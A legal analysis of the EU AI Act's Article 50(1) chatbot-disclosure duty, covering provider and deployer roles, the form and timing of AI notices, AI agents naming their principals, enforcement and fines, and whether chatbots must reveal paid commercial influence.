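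There is a good argument that customising a rented chatbot does not make a business its provider. Suppliers of customer-service chatbots expect each customer to fill in a name, a tone and some instructions. The Commission describes a deployer as the party that decides what a system is used for and how, even without technical control over it. A business that tells a rented chatbot to sell coffee machines, and which ones to mention first, fits that description well.

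On the other hand, instructions can turn a general-purpose system into a product with a different purpose. They can also change its behaviour as much as light retraining would, and the Commission gives retraining as its example of a modification that creates a new provider. It would be odd if a shop became a provider by adding a little training data but not by giving the system the same preferences as instructions.

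Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to practice* treats the distinction between deployer and provider as a matter of degree. The range runs from a thin interface over a finished chatbot, where the company remains a deployer, to an in-house workflow with its own purpose. The piece is about the duty to mark generated content in Article 50(2), but the definition of provider is the same. Digitalzentrum Chemnitz, a German advice centre, raised a similar question about companies that adapt a text-generating model through "pre-prompt engineering".

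On this approach, a shop that adds a few lines to a supplier's ready-made sales chatbot is most likely a deployer. A shop that rents access to a bare model, connects it to a product catalogue, writes long instructions and launches the result as its own assistant is most likely a provider. In the second case, nobody else has supplied a finished shopping chatbot, so if the shop were not the provider, it would be hard to say who owed customers the notice. Many chatbots will fall between these two cases, and only a court can settle where the line between deployer and provider is.

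### The party bound may not be the party that profits

If the shop is only a deployer, the supplier must give the AI notice, while the shop decides what the chatbot promotes. The supplier may not know that the shop has told the chatbot to promote three coffee machines, even if that instruction is stored on the supplier's servers. The supplier can build "You are interacting with an AI system" into every copy of its product because that is true for every customer, but it would have to ask each shop about its profit margins before it could add a true statement about them.

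This limits what Article 50(1) could achieve, even if a court decided that the notice had to include commercial influence. The duty would still fall on the provider, which in this version of the third case is the supplier, and the supplier doesn't have that information. It could require shops by contract to disclose their sales goals, but it would have to rely on what they told it. If the shop had built the same chatbot itself, it would have both the duty and the information. So who is responsible depends on how the shop obtained its software, which makes no difference to the customer.

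The first two cases have less of a mismatch. The company that runs a general-purpose chatbot under its own name is normally its provider, and it also takes the advertiser's money, so it knows about the payment and could disclose it. The coffee-machine brand that pays is probably neither provider nor deployer, because buying a mention does not put the chatbot under its authority. The European Commission similarly considers that a company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI.

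In the fourth case, a comparison company that built its chatbot is the provider and also collects the commission. A company that rented a finished chatbot could be in the same position as the shop with the system prompt. The seller in the fifth case may also have rented its agent from a developer. The Commission expects agents to disclose more than other chatbots, so the provider of a rented agent has to design it to disclose information that only the seller can supply.

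A deployer could hide the AI notice, for example by covering it with the shop's own chat window. The Commission does not explain in its discussion of Article 50(1) who would then be liable. The provider's duty continues whoever deploys the system, so a provider that lets deployers switch off the notice is taking a risk.

### National authorities and the AI Office

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules and now the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises certain systems alone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act in July, gives it two main groups:

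- AI systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system.
- AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries.

The first group has exceptions, such as systems related to certain regulated products, but these should rarely affect shopping chatbots. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the new powers from 2 August 2026, the same day the AI notice became mandatory.

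ChatGPT belongs to the first group, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the models behind it. A shop that builds its own assistant on another company's model normally answers to a national authority. If the shop instead deploys a finished chatbot from the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer as provider but has no exclusive power over the shop. So two chatbots that look identical to customers could have different supervisors.

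Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and authorities can act on their own initiative. A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

An official can easily check for a missing AI notice by opening the chatbot. For harder questions, the European Union's amendments allow the AI Office to order a company to give it access to an AI system, explain how the system works, preserve documents, and let officials inspect its premises and books. These powers could in principle reveal a system prompt or ranking method that customers cannot see.

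However, the AI Office may use information that it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it checked a chatbot's AI notice and found documents showing an undisclosed payment from a coffee-machine brand, it apparently could not use them to enforce consumer law. The consumer authority would have to use its own powers to obtain the evidence separately.

### Fines, and enforcement so far

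The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. A small shop with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. A large retailer with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is €9 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

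Actual fines will presumably be far lower in most cases. The European Commission tells authorities to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was negligent or deliberate, and how well the company cooperated. The AI Office can also close a case by accepting a company's commitments and making them binding.

The EU's voluntary code of practice does not cover the AI notice, so it cannot reduce these risks, and a chatbot provider has to defend its own choice of notice. For the duties the code does cover, a company that signs can expect authorities to focus on whether it follows the code, and they may count this in its favour when setting a fine.

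No fine or formal case over a missing AI notice appears to have become public by early December. This is only weak evidence that companies are complying, because four months is a short time for an investigation and a small national case might attract little attention abroad. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, naming the companies, but it need not publish every complaint it receives.

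National enforcement may also start slowly. The European Union's legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because of delays in setting up national authorities, according to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus. They did not postpone the AI notice, so in some countries the duty may have begun before the authority was ready to enforce it.

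## What the notice must say, when, and what AI agents must add

The only fact an AI notice must convey under Article 50(1) is that the person is interacting with an AI system. The Act prescribes no wording, but in its Guidelines the European Commission expects the notice to state explicitly that the other party to the conversation is artificial and not human. It also expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on somebody's behalf, to disclose whom they are acting for. Of everything the Commission asks of chatbots, this is the closest to a commercial disclosure, but the wording of the Act offers little support for it.

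### Clear, distinguishable and on time

Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, to meet the applicable accessibility rules, and to be given no later than the first interaction. The Commission explains "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from surrounding information. A notice fails if people can easily miss it in normal use, so an accurate sentence in pale grey type between a cookie banner and a discount offer would probably fail.

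Article 50 adds no accessibility rules, so providers have to check existing ones, such as the EU directive on the accessibility of products and services. If children may use the chatbot, they must be able to understand the notice too.

Providers can choose the form of the notice. The Commission's examples include a plain-language banner, an opening message in which the chatbot identifies itself as AI, and a spoken sentence at the start of a phone call. The Commission recommends placing written notices near the box where the user types and, where appropriate, combining several forms, such as an opening message and a permanent "AI" badge. A distinctive sound may help blind users but is not enough without words.

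The Commission considers these insufficient on their own:

- a disclosure in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a watermark or metadata that the user cannot perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)

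The last item caused some disagreement. The Commission objects to technical descriptions that do not explain "the function or implications of the system for the user" and its artificial origin. AFME, a lobby group for large banks, asked the Commission in its *Consultation Response* (2026) to delete this passage from the draft Guidelines. AFME argued that the passage seemed to require an explanation of what the system does, which Article 50(1) does not require, and that it conflicted with the Commission's own model sentence, "You are interacting with an AI system". The Commission kept both. Since the model sentence explains neither function nor implications, the passage is probably best read as a warning against jargon.

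### Two notices for the same chatbot

Suppose a shop's chatbot helps customers choose a coffee machine. This notice should comply:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It can help you choose a coffee machine.

The shop displays the notice at the top of the chat window before the customer types anything, in normal-sized text that a screen reader can read aloud. A small "AI" badge stays beside the text box. The customer doesn't need to know what a language model is or click on anything. The notice's second sentence is optional.

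This one should fail:

> Hi, I'm Marta, your personal coffee expert and shopping assistant!

A photograph of a smiling woman appears beside it. A line at the bottom of the page reads "Services on this website use AI" and links to the terms and conditions.

"Assistant" could describe a person or a program, and the name and photograph suggest a person. The line at the bottom doesn't reveal which services use AI. The Slovenian regulator AKOS would also reject "I am a digital assistant", so adding "digital" to Marta's greeting would not help much.

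Even together, these elements don't make a clear notice, although the shop could point out that the Commission calls each one insufficient only "when used alone". A customer could read the greeting, buy a €190 machine and never scroll down.

The shop could probably keep the name if the greeting read "I'm Marta, an AI system". The photograph is riskier, because it suggests a human to anyone who skims the notice. The first notice would comply whether or not the shop had told the chatbot to push its three most profitable machines, unless Article 50(1) also covers commercial purpose.

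### When one notice is enough

In the Commission's view, one prominent notice before a person's first interaction with the system will usually be enough. This applies to each person separately, so a notice to one member of a household does not cover the others.

It is less clear whether a customer who comes back a week later must be shown the notice again. In one passage the Commission refers to the first interaction with a particular person, which suggests the old notice still counts. In another it calls for the information at least once at the start of an interactive session. The cautious solution is to show the notice in every session, which takes the provider almost no effort.

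A notice at the end of a conversation is too late. If an employee starts a chat and a chatbot takes over partway through, the notice is due at the takeover, because that is when the customer first interacts with the AI system.

Some conversations probably need reminders. The Commission names several such contexts:

- financial, insurance, legal and health advice, and complaints handling, where users run a greater risk of being misled
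- AI companions and other systems to which users may become attached
- long conversations in sensitive or immersive settings, for example with somebody in distress
- systems that interact with vulnerable people, such as children or the elderly
- AI agents, where people need to stay aware of what the agent is doing and in control of it

Advice on coffee machines isn't on the list. But the same chatbot may need reminders if a customer returns to complain about a leak, or if the chatbot starts advising on insurance for the machine. A provider that wants one setting for the whole chatbot would have to use the stricter one.

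The entry on vulnerable people is hard to apply because the Commission assumes elsewhere that a chatbot open to the general public will have vulnerable users. Read literally, the entry would then require reminders for nearly every consumer chatbot, contradicting the statement that a single notice suffices "in most instances". The Commission presumably means chatbots that vulnerable people are especially likely to use. AKOS goes further and recommends repeating the notice several times during use, particularly for vulnerable groups.

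The Commission sets no interval, in minutes or messages, for repeating the notice. It warns providers about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. A permanent badge partly avoids this problem because it doesn't interrupt users, though they may stop noticing it too.

### When the customer asks

The Commission also expects providers to design their chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks what they are, according to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026).

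The same applies if the conversation suggests that the person has mistaken the chatbot for a human. A customer who writes "You must be tired, Marta, when does your shift end?" hasn't asked whether Marta is human, but probably thinks she is. The chatbot should correct the mistake before it goes back to discussing coffee machines.

A banner cannot do this, so the provider has to shape the chatbot's answers through training or the system prompt, and test the result. A shop that rents the chatbot could undermine this by instructing it to always stay in the role of Marta. Because the duty falls on the provider, a careful provider would make its own instruction override the shop's.

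The Commission's expectation has a fairly solid basis in Article 50(1), since people are hardly "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" if the system later denies it. But it covers only questions about the chatbot's nature and the origin of the interaction. It does not cover a question about money, such as "Does the shop earn more when I buy the €190 machine?", though a false answer could still breach consumer law.

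### What AI agents must disclose

The Commission's rule for agents covers any that can interact with people while carrying out a task. Its examples include making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things. The provider must design the agent to disclose that it is artificial and to identify "the person on whose behalf they are acting". Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) takes "person" to include organisations, which must be right, since most agents that sell things will act for companies.

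Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will contact a human or another program. For example, either a clerk or a program might read an agent's email to a shop's general address. In such cases, the provider must build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely. The Commission writes here only that the agent should disclose itself "as such", so it is unclear whether the agent must also name its principal, the person it acts for, in every such message.

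The rule also covers chains of agents. If one agent negotiates a price and another passes the offer to the customer, the first is not exempt merely because it never communicates with the customer directly.

An agent also has to tell its own user that it is an AI, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting. For example, an agent sent to buy a coffee machine should identify itself again when it asks for permission to pay, including when it has relied on information from another AI system, such as a seller's agent.

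### How the rule changed between May and July

The European Commission consulted on its draft from 8 May to 3 June 2026, according to Covington (2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* had a much shorter rule for agents than the final text, which is also stricter on several other points.

| | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
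| Agents covered | Those designed to interact with people | Those capable of interacting with people |
| What an agent discloses | That it is AI | That it is AI, and on whose behalf it acts |
| If contact with a human is uncertain | Instruct the agent to disclose itself where contact is likely | Also build this into the architecture |
| Disclosure to the agent's own user | No separate rule | At key steps and at every new interaction |
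| Questions about the system's nature | Providers "encouraged" to ensure disclosure | Providers must ensure disclosure |
| Reminders in riskier contexts | "May be necessary" | "Likely to be necessary", with a longer list of contexts |

Conventus Law thought even the draft went further than the Act, which never uses the word "agent". The Commission had considered adding rules on agents to the Digital Omnibus and decided against it.

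The duty to name the principal was not in the draft, so respondents to the consultation had no text on it to criticise. AFME, for example, asked instead whether agents could disclose once per session or had to do so at each interaction.

Law firms noticed the change. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* described the Commission's reading of Article 50(1) as "decisively agentic". Official summaries have given the change less prominence. AKOS's explainer and the European Commission's question-and-answer page both cover agents without mentioning the principal. The omission may just be for brevity, but it doesn't suggest that regulators see the duty as a priority.

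### Does Article 50(1) support it?

The wording of Article 50(1) does not mention who is behind the AI system, but the Commission reasons that people need to know the origin of the interaction, who has delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences.

The best argument for the rule comes from the purpose of Article 50. The Commission says that its transparency duties are meant to reduce impersonation and fraud and to help people make informed decisions. A person who receives an offer from an anonymous agent may know that the agent is AI but not know who would deliver the coffee machine, or whom to sue if it never arrived. This problem rarely arises with an ordinary shop chatbot, because the customer has gone to the shop's website.

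Another possible basis for requiring an agent to name its principal is recital 27 of the Act, quoted in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025). It describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability", and naming the principal would make an agent's actions easier to trace. But the recital lists traceability separately from making people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, and Article 50(1) repeats only the second. This suggests that the legislature left traceability out of this duty, and a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

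The exception for obvious cases also fits the rule badly. An agent with an unmistakably robotic voice might not have to disclose anything, not even its principal, although listeners can't tell from the voice who that is.

A court could accept the Commission's reading as a sensible way to achieve the Act's purpose. But a court seems somewhat more likely to treat naming the principal as good practice and refuse to uphold a fine based only on the name's absence. Reed Smith makes the milder point that the extent of the Commission's expectations for agents is not obvious from Article 50. Most honest sellers will want to name themselves anyway, so the question will mainly matter for agents whose principals prefer to stay hidden.

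### Credentials that somebody can check

An agent can give a false name. The Commission therefore suggests that agents disclose their identity verifiably "to the extent feasible", and mentions electronic attestations of attributes. These are digital statements, recognised under an EU regulation on electronic identification, that confirm facts about their holder. Holders can store them in the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an official app for identity documents, or in the European Business Wallet, which was still a proposal when the Commission published the Guidelines.

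For a seller's agent, a trusted issuer might check that the seller exists and has authorised the agent to make offers, then sign a statement confirming both. The agent would send the statement with its offer, and software on the customer's side would check the signature. The check would fail if somebody had altered the statement or forged the signature.

A footnote in the May draft already mentioned verifying an agent's "identity, attributes, and authorisations", so the Commission was thinking about who authorises agents before it required them to disclose this.

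Credentials are optional and can only supplement a notice that people can read, because the Commission does not accept machine-readable marks alone. They would also confirm only what the issuer had checked. For example, a valid credential could prove that an agent worked for a particular shop without revealing that a manufacturer was paying the shop to promote its machines.

### The seller's agent in case 5

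In the fifth coffee-machine case, the seller's agent could begin its first message like this:

> I am an AI agent acting for Example Coffee Ltd. We have a machine that may interest you, for €190.

This contains both facts, and the customer reads them before the offer. If the agent had written only "I am an AI agent with an offer for you", it would have met the wording of Article 50(1) but not the Commission's rule. If the seller has rented the agent, the provider can build in a field for the company's name and block the agent from sending messages until the seller fills it in.

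The rule doesn't require the agent to disclose its negotiating position. For example, an agent with information that the seller would accept €160 may still ask for €190.

The same rule also applies to agents acting for consumers. If a consumer sends an agent to ask ten shops for their best price, and humans answer, the agent should disclose on whose behalf it is asking. The Commission doesn't discuss whether "on behalf of a private customer" would be enough. A human shopper can ask for a price without giving a name, so it would be strange if a shopper lost that privacy by using an agent.

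OpenAI's test of Sponsored Agents in the United States resembles case 5, except that the user starts the conversation by clicking on an advertisement. If OpenAI brought these agents to Europe, each would presumably have to disclose that it is AI and name the business it acts for.

### A sponsor who pays but gives no instructions

Suppose the agent in case 5 offers the €190 machine because the machine's manufacturer pays the seller €15 for each one sold. The manufacturer has never told the seller or the agent what to say. It is doubtful that the agent acts "on behalf of" the manufacturer in the Commission's sense.

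The Commission's reasons for the rule concern delegated authority and accountability. The agent makes its offers for the seller, and the manufacturer has delegated no authority, so naming the seller seems to satisfy the rule.

Other EU law supports this. Under Article 26 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, online platforms must identify the person on whose behalf they present an advertisement and, if somebody else paid for it, that person too. The legislature evidently thought that the two could differ, but the Commission's rule for agents mentions only one of them.

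The Commission asks on whose behalf an AI agent acts in the task as a whole, and that is not necessarily the manufacturer that profits from a sale. One could reasonably reply that perhaps the manufacturer should count as well if the agent's recommendation is really a paid advertisement. Under the DSA, platforms must disclose on whose behalf they present an advertisement, and for one that promotes a coffee machine, that would often be the manufacturer, even if it had said little about the wording. But the DSA rule concerns a single advertisement, while the recommendation is only one part of the agent's task.

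The rule therefore probably doesn't cover a sponsor that only pays. The case for covering the manufacturer would be stronger if it also told the agent to offer its machine first and never to go below €170, because it would then be directing part of the negotiation. A sponsor that wanted to stay unnamed could pay without giving instructions. It would lose little, since a seller that earns €15 on one machine and €2 on another already has a reason to promote the first.

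In case 4, naming the principal could even mislead the customer. Suppose the comparison chatbot can also order the machine, which makes it an agent. It might truthfully tell both a shop's employee and the customer that it is acting for the customer, while commissions influence its ranking. The customer could easily take that statement as a promise of loyalty. The European Law Institute, an association that drafts model laws, deals with this danger separately in its model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), these rules include provisions on conflicts of interest between the consumer and the assistant's supplier, but they are not binding.

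## Does Article 50(1) require a chatbot to reveal its commercial purpose?

Article 50(1) probably requires a chatbot to disclose only that it is an AI system, not who profits from its answers. A serious argument for the opposite view is based on what the notice is meant to achieve, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

Article 50(1), as published on the European Commission's Article 50 page, requires providers to design chatbots so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless "this is obvious" to the average consumer. The dispute is over whether to read this sentence narrowly or broadly.

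The narrow reading goes like this:

1. The sentence specifies what people must learn, which is that they are interacting with an AI system.
2. A commercial interest is a separate fact, and a person can know either one without the other.
3. Where EU law makes companies disclose commercial interests, it does so in other provisions.
4. So a provider that gives a proper AI notice has done everything Article 50(1) requires.

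And the broad reading:

1. The AI notice exists to protect people from deception and to help them decide how far to trust a chatbot.
2. People cannot decide that properly if they don't know that somebody has paid for the recommendation.
3. Courts should interpret a duty so that it achieves its purpose.
4. So informing people about the interaction includes informing them about the commercial interest behind it.

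The Court of Justice normally considers a provision's wording, context and purpose together, and sometimes its drafting history. Wording, context and history favour the narrow reading, while the argument for the broad reading is based mainly on purpose.

### The wording and its exception

In Article 50(1), the words "informed that" introduce only one fact: that the person is interacting with an AI system. The legislature could have written "informed about the AI system", which would have left room to argue that more must be disclosed, or it could have added a list. It also had a recent model for a rule requiring chatbots to disclose who paid for advertising. Article 26 of the DSA, which dates from October 2022, when the AI Act was still under negotiation, requires online platforms to identify whoever paid for an advertisement.

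The exception for obvious cases also fits only the narrow reading. Suppose a software company pays to have a coding assistant for professional developers recommend its products. The assistant needs no AI notice because it is obviously an AI. If Article 50(1) covered commercial interests, the exception would also remove the duty to disclose the payment, whereas a similar assistant on a public website would have to disclose it. Whether users learned about the payment would depend on how obvious it was that they were talking to a machine, even though that has no bearing on the payment.

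The exception in Article 50(1) contains a single "this", which refers to interacting with an AI system. The wording therefore doesn't support applying the exception to each fact separately, as a supporter of the broad reading could argue it should. Under that approach, a chatbot that is obviously an AI would still have to disclose a hidden sponsor, which would be sensible policy.

Article 50(1) may also apply too early to cover a chatbot's commercial purpose. It is a duty about design, and the European Commission expects providers to meet it by the time they put a chatbot on the market. The provider knows by then that the chatbot is an AI system, but a shop that rents it might agree six months later to promote a manufacturer's coffee machines. If the shop is only a deployer, Article 50(1) doesn't require it to disclose that agreement.

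These arguments come from the Act itself, so they would matter even to a court that ignored the Guidelines completely.

### What the Commission leaves to other laws

In point 50 of the Guidelines, the Commission says that Article 50(1) does not affect consumer, data protection and other digital laws, which may require disclosures "not specific to the AI origin of the interaction". It adds that consumer law imposes general information duties, whereas the AI notice is meant to keep people aware that they are dealing with an AI. This suggests that the AI notice concerns AI origin, and that information about money falls under those other laws.

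This is good evidence of what the Commission thinks, but the argument is weaker than it looks, because two laws can require the same disclosure. In the Commission's own example in point 50, a service such as an AI companion app, consumer law may require the seller to disclose the AI before the customer signs up, and Article 50(1) requires an AI notice when the conversation starts. The two laws could in principle overlap on payment too, so consumer rules on hidden advertising don't rule out a similar duty under Article 50(1).

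The European Commission (2026) was more explicit in its May consultation draft, where it wrote that the DSA requires platforms to inform users about their advertising practices, among other things, and that this was "a different type of information" from the AI notice. In the final version, it kept the comparison with the DSA but dropped the reference to advertising. It mentions only recommender systems and their main ranking parameters, and says that those duties have "a different scope and purpose".

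This is more likely an edit than a retreat, since nothing in the final text moves advertising into Article 50(1). However, one of the Commission's reasons for separating the two sets of duties is that recommender systems don't normally interact with users directly. That reason does not apply to the fourth coffee-machine case, where a chatbot ranks the machines and discusses them with the customer.

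Point 105 is a closer comparison. It concerns Article 50(3), which requires deployers to inform people "of the operation" of an emotion recognition system. The Commission says the Act does not require them to give "the reasons for the system's operation". Article 50(3) would therefore require a shop that uses cameras to infer its customers' moods to disclose that the system is running, but not that it uses the results to time its sales pitches.

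Article 50(3) requires that people be informed "of the operation" of a system, which is looser wording than "that they are interacting" with one in Article 50(1). It would be easier to argue that the looser phrase includes the system's purpose, so if it doesn't, the tighter one presumably doesn't either.

However, the Commission notes in the same sentence that data protection law already requires the information missing from Article 50(3), so people will still receive it even if Article 50(3) is narrow. A narrow Article 50(1) is equally harmless only if some other law reliably ensures that commercial interests in chatbots are disclosed.

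The Commission takes a similar view of machine-readable marks. It says in point 94 that they concern how content came about, not "who created the content". Its reason was to protect creators' personal data, so this supports the narrow reading only a little.

### What Parliament tried to add in 2023

The chatbot rule began as Article 52(1) of the Commission's 2021 proposal. It required the same disclosure as today's rule, that people were interacting with an AI system.

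Parliament wanted more. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its record of the legislative procedure, shows that it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The amendments, from June 2023, appear beside the original proposal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. "Where appropriate and relevant", the notice would also have had to include:

- which functions used AI
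- whether there was human oversight
- who was responsible for the decision-making process
- what rights people had to object to the system, to seek an explanation and to go to court.

Parliament would also have let the AI system, its provider or its "user" give the information. In the proposal, "user" meant roughly what the Act now calls a deployer, so a shop that rented a chatbot could have informed its customers itself.

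None of these additions became law. Algolia's *Article 52*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement between Parliament and the member states, has almost the same opening sentence as the final Act. The negotiators limited the duty in that sentence to systems that interact "directly" with people and added the average consumer as the test of what is obvious, but they left the content of the notice as it had been in 2021.

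A second amendment from Parliament would have required the label on a deep fake to include, whenever possible, the name of the person or company that made it. The final text of Article 50(4) omits this requirement too.

The legislature had a longer notice before it and adopted the short one, so a court would have to be bold to read a duty to disclose payment into Article 50(1).

The outcome does not show why the negotiators dropped the list. They may have considered it redundant or traded it for something else. Parliament's amendment also did not mention advertising, payment or profit, so dropping the list does not show that the legislature rejected a commercial disclosure.

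Parliament's version would in any case have been little help to somebody buying a coffee machine. In the second case, where a brand has secretly paid for a mention, the notice might have named the company responsible for the chatbot, but probably not the brand. In the third case, it might have named the shop, which the customer already knows from being on its website.

The legislature had another opportunity to require disclosure of commercial purpose in July 2026, when it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. By then OpenAI had been testing advertisements in the United States for five months. The Commission's page shows an amendment to only one paragraph of Article 50, the seventh, which covers codes of practice. The omission is weak evidence of what the legislature intended, because the Omnibus was a package of simplifications and an odd place to add a new disclosure duty.

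### What the notice is for

The broad reading's first premise is partly right. *Recital 132*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, introduces these duties and refers to "specific risks of impersonation or deception". Point 28 of the Commission's Guidelines sets out more ambitious aims: informed decisions, less overreliance and better-adjusted trust.

The Commission presents these aims as an explanation of recital 132, but the recital doesn't mention decisions, reliance or trust. The Commission added these, and the broad reading depends on them. That reading's premise about trust therefore rests on a non-binding document, while the part of the explanation with firmer support concerns only impersonation and deception.

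Deception alone might be enough. The recital refers to impersonation *or* deception, so deception presumably covers more than posing as a human. A chatbot that seems to be a neutral adviser while a brand pays for its advice would fit the ordinary meaning of "deception" well.

But the recital also specifies the remedy, which is to notify people that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission likewise says in point 9 that informing people about "the AI-origin of interaction and content" will help them make informed decisions. Both texts give the legislature's aim together with the means chosen to achieve it. A court can use a law's purpose to choose between possible meanings of an unclear phrase, but it has much less freedom to add a second means just because the first achieves only part of the aim.

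The argument from trust would also justify requiring many other disclosures. A person choosing a coffee machine could adjust their trust better if they knew how often the chatbot was wrong, when the shop last updated its catalogue, or whether the model was trained on manufacturers' marketing. Disclosing any of this would serve the purposes in point 28. If purpose alone determined the content of the notice, no provider could be sure that its notice was complete.

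Supporters of the broad reading could limit it to facts whose concealment would deceive the average consumer. That limit seems workable, but it is close to the test consumer law already applies to hidden advertising, so Article 50(1) would largely duplicate that law.

In a paper on Article 50 published with CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, Barata Mir warned against using the Article to address "societal problems of trust". He wanted regulators to impose only what was strictly necessary, but accepted that avoiding deception might sometimes require information about "specific characteristics of the disclosed interaction". He gave no examples and may not have had payment in mind. He left the code of practice to clarify the matter, but the code does not cover Article 50(1).

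### Manipulation, function and a missing word

Some passages in the Guidelines seem to call for more than a notice that the user is dealing with an AI. In point 36, the Commission says notices should inform people properly, "avoiding any risks of deception or manipulation". The May draft mentioned only deception. The addition of manipulation seems to support the broad reading, because a hidden instruction to push expensive coffee machines is arguably manipulation.

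However, the sentence describes how to inform people about "the artificial origin of the interaction", without adding to what they must be told. The Commission also changed the sentence to call for "feasible and proportionate disclosures", which suggests a narrower duty. And a literal reading would make compliance impossible, because no notice could avoid every risk of manipulation.

Point 36 could still support a smaller duty. Suppose the comparison chatbot in the fourth case opens with "I am an impartial AI adviser". Customers learn that it is an AI, but the notice deceives them because commissions affect the ranking. A regulator could reasonably argue that this is not a proper notice. However, the company could solve the problem by deleting "impartial", without mentioning the commissions.

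In point 38, the Commission criticises technical notices that do not explain "the function or implications of the system for the user". This is probably only a warning against jargon, though one could argue that a sales chatbot's function is to sell and that a slanted recommendation is an important implication. Even if a notice did have to explain the function, "I can help you choose a coffee machine" would probably be enough. Adding that the shop prefers certain machines is good practice but not required.

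The draft contained a better clue supporting the broad reading, but the Commission removed it. The draft said that helpdesk chatbots, for example, need an AI notice because users might see their "recommendations or other generated content" as "neutral or human-generated". The final version drops the recommendations and the word "neutral", and refers instead to "replies to queries" that users may see as "human-generated".

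The draft example treated false neutrality as part of the problem, but its remedy was still an AI notice, not a commercial disclosure. The Commission gave no reason for the change, and a court would probably give it little weight. It is still modest evidence that the Commission will follow the narrow reading when it enforces the rule.

The rule for AI agents shows that the Commission is willing to go beyond the Act's wording, as Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* also observes. But the Commission expects only agents to disclose whom they act for, which suggests that it did not think ordinary chatbots had to disclose anything similar.

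### How much it helps to know that it is a machine

If the narrow reading is right, the notice may be of little use to people who already know that they are using a chatbot.

An experiment on political content illustrates the problem. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. They rebuilt the feature from instructions X had published and gave it 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok produced three claims about each post in each of five rounds, for a total of 1,170.

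For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the difference in support at 24 percentage points. They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time, and the bias was no longer statistically significant without the one that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives".

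Someone who asks Grok to explain a post already knows that an AI is writing the explanation. They would learn nothing new from an AI notice, and it would not disclose the guideline. The researchers could find the cause because X had published its instructions.

The experiment covered one political topic and did not measure whether readers changed their minds. People may be more or less resistant to slanted answers about a product such as a coffee machine. But the experiment is good evidence that a single line of instructions can slant a chatbot's answers without any sign in the interface.

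Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that EU law has a "severe accountability gap" for this kind of steering. They find it unclear whether the Act's rules on general-purpose models require providers to test for or disclose it. Their legal analysis doesn't discuss Article 50(1), but on the narrow reading, the AI notice would not fill the gap. They think labelling all AI-generated content might make people read it more critically, and they call for research into how labels affect trust.

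Li, Yi and Chen give another reason to doubt that a short notice is enough. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), they argue that fluent and apparently accurate answers can lead people to stop checking, so a more accurate chatbot may earn more trust than it deserves. To judge an answer, users need to be able to follow its reasoning or see how uncertain it is. The paper is about errors and distortions, not advertising, but a recommendation can also be slanted when every sentence in it is accurate.

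Reliance on chatbots doesn't seem to depend on mistaking them for people, either. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that users may rely heavily on a model's answer even when it is false. People who use a chatbot in place of a search engine generally know it is a machine, so reminding them is unlikely to achieve much of what the Commission hopes for in point 28.

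### Why a narrow duty may still be worth having

The notice has some value for shoppers. If Marta, the shop's chatbot with a human name, writes "I've had this machine at home for two years and I love it", a customer who knows that Marta is software can ignore this invented claim, which would be useful evidence if it came from a person. Some customers might also buy something out of politeness after a friendly salesperson had spent half an hour with them, but they need not feel that way about a program.

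A narrow duty is also easy to follow and enforce. Every provider can tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and an official can quickly check for that notice. To enforce a duty to disclose commercial purpose, a regulator would first have to decide which purposes counted. Nearly every company that runs a chatbot hopes to profit from it somehow, whether through sales, subscriptions or advertising, so a notice that said only this would help few users.

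A useful disclosure would have to be more specific, such as "We earn a commission if you buy one of these machines, and this affects the order in which we list them". To check that statement, a regulator would need the contracts and the ranking method, which is much more work than checking that a banner is present.

The size of the possible fines is another reason to read Article 50(1) narrowly. EU courts expect a penalty to have a clear legal basis, and a company that had displayed the Commission's model sentence could reasonably object that it was never told to disclose its profit margins.

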